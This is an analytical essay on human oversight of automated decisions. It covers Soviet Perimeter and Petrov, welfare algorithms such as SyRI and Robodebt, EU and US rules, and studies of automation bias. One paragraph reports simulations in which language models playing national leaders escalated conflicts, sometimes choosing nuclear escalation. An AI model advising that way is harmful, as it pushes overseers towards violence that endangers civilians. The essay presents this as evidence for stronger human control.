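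Accounts differ on whether a person had to give that order. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the American nuclear expert Bruce Blair (1993) described thousands of warheads launching automatically once the top commanders were dead. Beudot puts three duty officers in the bunker. According to HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page by radio hobbyists, the system first checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it couldn't, it passed launch authority to whoever was on duty, bypassing the normal chain of command. The policy institute RAND describes a launch without oversight from national leaders, which fits either version.

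The evidence for a crew is better because much of it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who visited the bunkers in the early 1980s (West Hawaii Today, 2012). David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that Soviet designers considered but rejected a fully automatic version. Yarynich told Hoffman that an officer in the bunker might well refuse to launch, since destroying the other half of the world would achieve nothing.

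Rivalry with the United States thus led the Soviet Union to remove all but three people from the decision to retaliate. Keeping these officers did little to weaken retaliation, because Perimeter was for use after an attack, and a strike ordered ten minutes later would have destroyed much the same cities. The officers could also prevent a catastrophe if the sensors were wrong.

Yarynich and another Soviet veteran, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, said Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who saw an uncertain warning could wait, because retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true and he was killed. On this account, automating one decision gave a person more time for another. But Yarynich also thought it was stupid to keep Perimeter secret, since it could deter only an enemy who knew about it. Secrecy would not have mattered if the system's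 only purpose had been to calm people in Moscow, so the designers probably intended both restraint and deterrence, or stressed the more attractive purpose afterwards.

### What a person can add to a warning

The best-known case of human judgement in nuclear command came before Perimeter was ready. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when its new satellite system reported one American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the alarm.

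An example with invented numbers shows how much the small number of missiles mattered. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, the system raises a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000, and it never misses an attack. An alarm is then about 100 times more likely to be false than real. Suppose also that half of false alarms involve five missiles or fewer, but only 1 in 100 real attacks would. An alarm showing so few missiles is then 50 times more likely again to be false, with odds of about 5,000 to 1 against a real attack.

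A programmer could have put this calculation into the software, but the system's designers had left it out, and Petrov supplied it. He had no authority to launch anything, and the leaders above him might also have doubted the warning, so a different report might not have led to war.

American officers had a similar advantage in June 1980, when a faulty computer chip at NORAD, the command that warned of attacks on North America, produced false reports of incoming missiles. According to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), duty officers at lower-level centres had one set of displays showing NORAD's analysis and another showing data directly from some of the sensors. Officers who saw missiles only on the first set had reason to doubt the warning. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had no such second source.

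### Promises about nuclear launch

Nuclear powers have since promised to keep people in the decision. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control over every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. China declined to join a similar commitment in September 2024, according to AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later in Lima, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House wording quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that China had never said so before.

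Biden and Xi's agreement not to give AI control over nuclear weapons required little of either country. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that neither had been about to do so, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Even so, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the agreement as the most significant result of a year of otherwise modest talks on AI between the two governments. Limits on the weapons themselves have been much harder to keep. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026, and China refuses to discuss the size of its arsenal.

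Biden left office two months after the Lima meeting, and the statement is not backed by a treaty or inspectors. On 13 May 2026, just before a summit between Xi and President Trump, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that the two leaders reaffirm it and discuss a hotline for emergencies caused by AI. Neither government appears to have renounced the statement.

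The statement also covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a president could keep that decision while AI interpreted the warnings and drafted the options. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes simulations in which five language models played national leaders. All five escalated conflicts at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. Those models are now old, but the experiment shows why the advice a leader receives matters as well as the final order. A leader with ten minutes to decide and only one analysis would be in a worse position than the duty officers of 1980.

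### How courts stopped two welfare systems

Governments have also given up systems that decided or shaped civil cases, usually after being sued. The Dutch government's SyRI (System Risk Indication) linked records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes and housing, and flagged people as likely to commit fraud. Officials used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. A coalition of civil-rights groups and a trade union federation sued, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The state had kept the risk model secret, so neither the court nor the people flagged could check how it worked.

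The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal. It did not lose much by stopping, because Dutch newspapers had already reported that the system had found little or no fraud. The ruling did not require officials to decide cases by themselves. SyRI only produced a list of people for officials to investigate, and the judges left open whether that amounted to an automated decision. They objected to secret and disproportionate use of data, and a government can meet that objection with a better-drafted law. In 2024 the Dutch parliament approved a law, called "Super SyRI" by opponents, that lets certain partnerships of public bodies pool and analyse personal data.

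The Australian government had much more to lose by ending Robodebt, which had calculated welfare debts from averaged incomes, because it was counting on the savings. Ending it also took longer. In March 2017 the legal scholar Terry Carney, then a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its method. Such rulings were unpublished and binding only in the individual case, so the department could keep using the method even as it lost appeals.

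Victoria Legal Aid then took the matter to the Federal Court. After Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, the department cut her debt to zero, which left her with little to sue over. In November 2019, during a second case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averaging alone. In May 2020 it promised to repay $721 million. An agency that can end each case by cancelling the claimant's debt can keep an unlawful system running for years, unless someone funds another case.

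The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and an independent body to monitor them. The government accepted both in principle in 2023 and later consulted on the framework. From 10 December 2026, a more modest reform passed in 2024 will require agencies and companies to disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they automate. Claimants will know more about who or what decides, but the rule does not give them a human decision-maker.

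### A right not to be decided by software

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that the law authorises with suitable safeguards.

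The last exception matters most for public bodies because a parliament can pass a law permitting its benefit office's software, as Finland has done. A bank has no such power over its own software. Under Article 22, governments must therefore authorise full automation openly, but they can do so whenever they have the votes.

The word "solely" might have been an even larger loophole, since an institution could have avoided the rule by having a clerk approve each result. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise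 neither company would have been accountable for the decision, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

This reasoning extends to public offices. Later that month Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work, and told a lower court to examine how much advisers relied on its estimates. By this standard, the Polish job centres whose clerks rejected fewer than 1 in 100 scores would probably have been making automated decisions.

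The EU's AI Act is also meant to prevent human control that exists in name only. It requires high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, to be designed so that people can understand the output, disregard it and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These overseers must also be made aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

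These duties were due to begin in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Supporters of the delay wanted to help European companies compete and said the technical standards were not ready. Concern about competition between firms helped delay a safeguard in public offices too, even though the EU had no foreign enemy to fear in welfare administration.

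The Act is less strict for the state in some respects. It does not apply to military systems. When remote biometric software identifies someone, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it, but if legislators consider this requirement disproportionate, they can waive it for police, border and asylum authorities.

### Congress, the Pentagon and the United Nations

American legislators have tried to write human judgement into military law, which would make it harder for the Pentagon to drop. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence act that would turn much of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons, into statute. The directive's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons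 Rules*, the draft would give it more content:

- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control.
- The system must give them adequate data and keep records of how it selected targets.
- The Pentagon must collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place.
- Nobody may use AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft omits a ban on AI choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology, and the Senate Armed Services Committee lists permission for a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems among the draft's highlights. The committee would also have the Pentagon study whether AI erodes soldiers' essential skills. A soldier who can no longer do a task is less able to notice when software gets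 it wrong. However, the testing office that would have to check the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

Democrats wrote most of this text, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Field interprets both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy (*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). Wilbanks and Chappell welcome the senators' efforts but argue that protection for civilians still has important gaps (*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, 2026).

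The draft then stalled. Senate leaders withdrew a motion to begin debate on 23 July (BillTrack50, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The House committee's draft had dealt with many of the same issues by telling the Pentagon to update its directive, with fewer specific demands. A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed on 8 December and includes a section that sets autonomy requirements for unmanned ships. The Senate committee's safeguards will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the act that both chambers finally pass.

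ARI, an American advocacy group, argues that supervision turns into rubber-stamping when operators have too little time. It proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. If the Israeli officers' account of Lavender is right, they spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target, four times the proposed minimum. A minimum time is easy to write into law and to check in a log, but it does not ensure that the operator has any information beyond what the software shows.

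International talks have moved more slowly. Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017 under the UN convention on conventional weapons, and their mandate asked them to draft elements of an agreement by 2026. They decide by consensus, so a single military power can block a result. The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote. In December 2024 it backed further talks by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against, and in 2025 the United States voted against a similar resolution. The opponents therefore include countries whose restraint would matter most. The assembly's resolutions are not binding, and neither forum has produced a treaty.

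### Whether the people who remain change anything

Even a law that succeeds in keeping people in place may not improve the decisions. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. Some prohibit decisions made by software alone, some require that officials be able to overrule the software, and some require the official's contribution to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them assume people can reliably recognise a system's mistakes, which the evidence does not support. The policies may then do harm by making a faulty system look safe and letting agencies blame the official when the system fails, like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones.

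Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the decision is suitable for one and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives could then reject the plan. This moves the important human decision from individual cases to the system as a whole. The approach would have suited Robodebt, where a competent review of the averaging rule in 2015 would have achieved more than thousands of clerks approving its results.

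The experiments on officials are less uniformly discouraging than Green's argument suggests. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three studies in the Netherlands in which participants used a prediction to help them make hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

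| Study | Participants | More willing to follow an algorithm than an expert? | More willing to follow advice that matched a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No | Yes, from either source |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

The first column of results counts against the idea that officials defer to a computer because it is a computer. The second study suggests a different problem, *selective adherence*, in which people accept advice about a member of an ethnic minority more readily when it is unfavourable. People who do this do not correct a biased system, and may make it worse. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that recent news of the childcare benefits scandal had made them wary of discrimination. If so, that wariness may fade as people forget the scandal. Unlike the Polish clerks, participants also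 had time to think and no supervisor to fear.

In a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations, some of which were discriminatory. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one, and their own preferences also affected their choices.

Soldiers may face a similar problem. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or a machine. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the best informed. The participants were members of the public, but the result suggests that a short training course could make operators trust AI more without making them better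 at judging its advice.

Evidence from real work shows that people can help. A child-protection office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used software to score reports of possible neglect, and for a time a fault made it display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were more likely to depart from the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They could compare the score with the caller's allegations and the family's records, just as the duty officers could compare two displays.

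How much a reviewer helps also depends on how accurate the software is. Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, and a reviewer corrects half of the errors. The reviewer may also overturn some of the 900 correct decisions, and overturning more than 50 of them, or about 5.6%, would do more harm than good. If better software makes only 20 errors, the reviewer corrects 10, and the limit falls to 10 of the 980 correct decisions, or about 1%. A reviewer who wrongly overturned 3% of correct decisions would therefore improve the first system and worsen the second.

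*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. Combining them tended to help where people alone did better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI alone did better. As AI improves, human review of each case will therefore become harder to defend on grounds of accuracy, and its defenders will have to rely more on other reasons, such as a claimant's interest in being heard by someone who can make an exception.

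### When restraint held

Perimeter, SyRI and Robodebt have some conditions in common that the talks on autonomous weapons lack.

| Case | Could one authority order restraint? | Could the public see victims? | Could someone sue? | Would a rival gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter's crew | Yes, the Soviet leadership | No | No | Hardly |
| SyRI | Yes, the government | Partly | Yes, civil-rights groups | No |
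| Robodebt | Yes, the government | Yes | Yes, after long delays | No |
| US autonomous weapons | Yes, but Congress and the president may differ | Rarely; most are abroad | Rarely | Perhaps |
| UN talks | No | Rarely | No | Yes, if it ignored the agreement |

Limits on automation lasted in the first three cases, where one authority could order them and no rival would have gained much. The Soviet leadership accepted limits without pressure from victims or a court because it had its own reason to fear an accidental launch. Welfare ministers had less to fear from their systems' mistakes, so people outside the government had to make those mistakes politically damaging. In Australia, public attention to the victims did this, but only after tribunal rulings and newspaper reports had failed to do so for more than two years.

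Five cases cannot establish which conditions are necessary, and they are not a fair sample. Systems that harm few people, or harm only people who never complain, seldom reach a court or a history book. The cases also differ in how much governments gave up by showing restraint. SyRI had achieved little and the Perimeter crew caused no important delay, so Robodebt is the only case in which a government gave up something it badly wanted. It did so because it expected to lose in court.

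Relying on a single authority is also a weakness, because that authority can end the restraint on its own. The same Soviet leadership could have removed the crew from the bunker, and a president can order the Pentagon to rewrite a directive. Restraint lasts longer if several bodies must agree to undo it, as they would have to if Congress put the Senate committee's rules into law, but that kind of restraint is also harder to introduce.

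### Firms under the same rules

Governments can also stop firms from removing people from decisions. If the law makes every firm keep people in its decisions, none loses business to another by obeying. Airlines would save money by flying with one pilot for part of a long flight, but European safety rules require two. In 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency found that flying with one pilot for part of the flight could not yet be shown to be as safe as flying with two throughout. Since 2025, California has required that a licensed clinician, not software alone, decide whether a health insurer may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary.

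Such rules work less well if a firm can comply cheaply. In the earlier example of two firms that process insurance claims, a human decision cost 10 and software cost 6. If the law requires a proper review that costs 4, both firms pay 10 and the firm that kept its people is no longer at a disadvantage. If a clerk's signature that costs 0.50 is enough to satisfy the inspector, the automated firm pays 6.50 and keeps most of its advantage. Competition then pushes every firm towards the most superficial review that the regulator will accept. A benefit office has no competitors to put it under that pressure, although a treasury that wants savings may do so.

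Firms can move work abroad or warn a government that strict rules will help foreign competitors, an argument that contributed to the delay of the AI Act. A benefit office cannot move, but the government that inspects it, unlike a regulator that inspects an insurer, shares in the money saved by leaving claims unread. The government can also change the law the office has broken. Restraint in public offices therefore depends heavily on courts and legislatures that the government of the day does not control, and on claimants who can afford to appeal to them.
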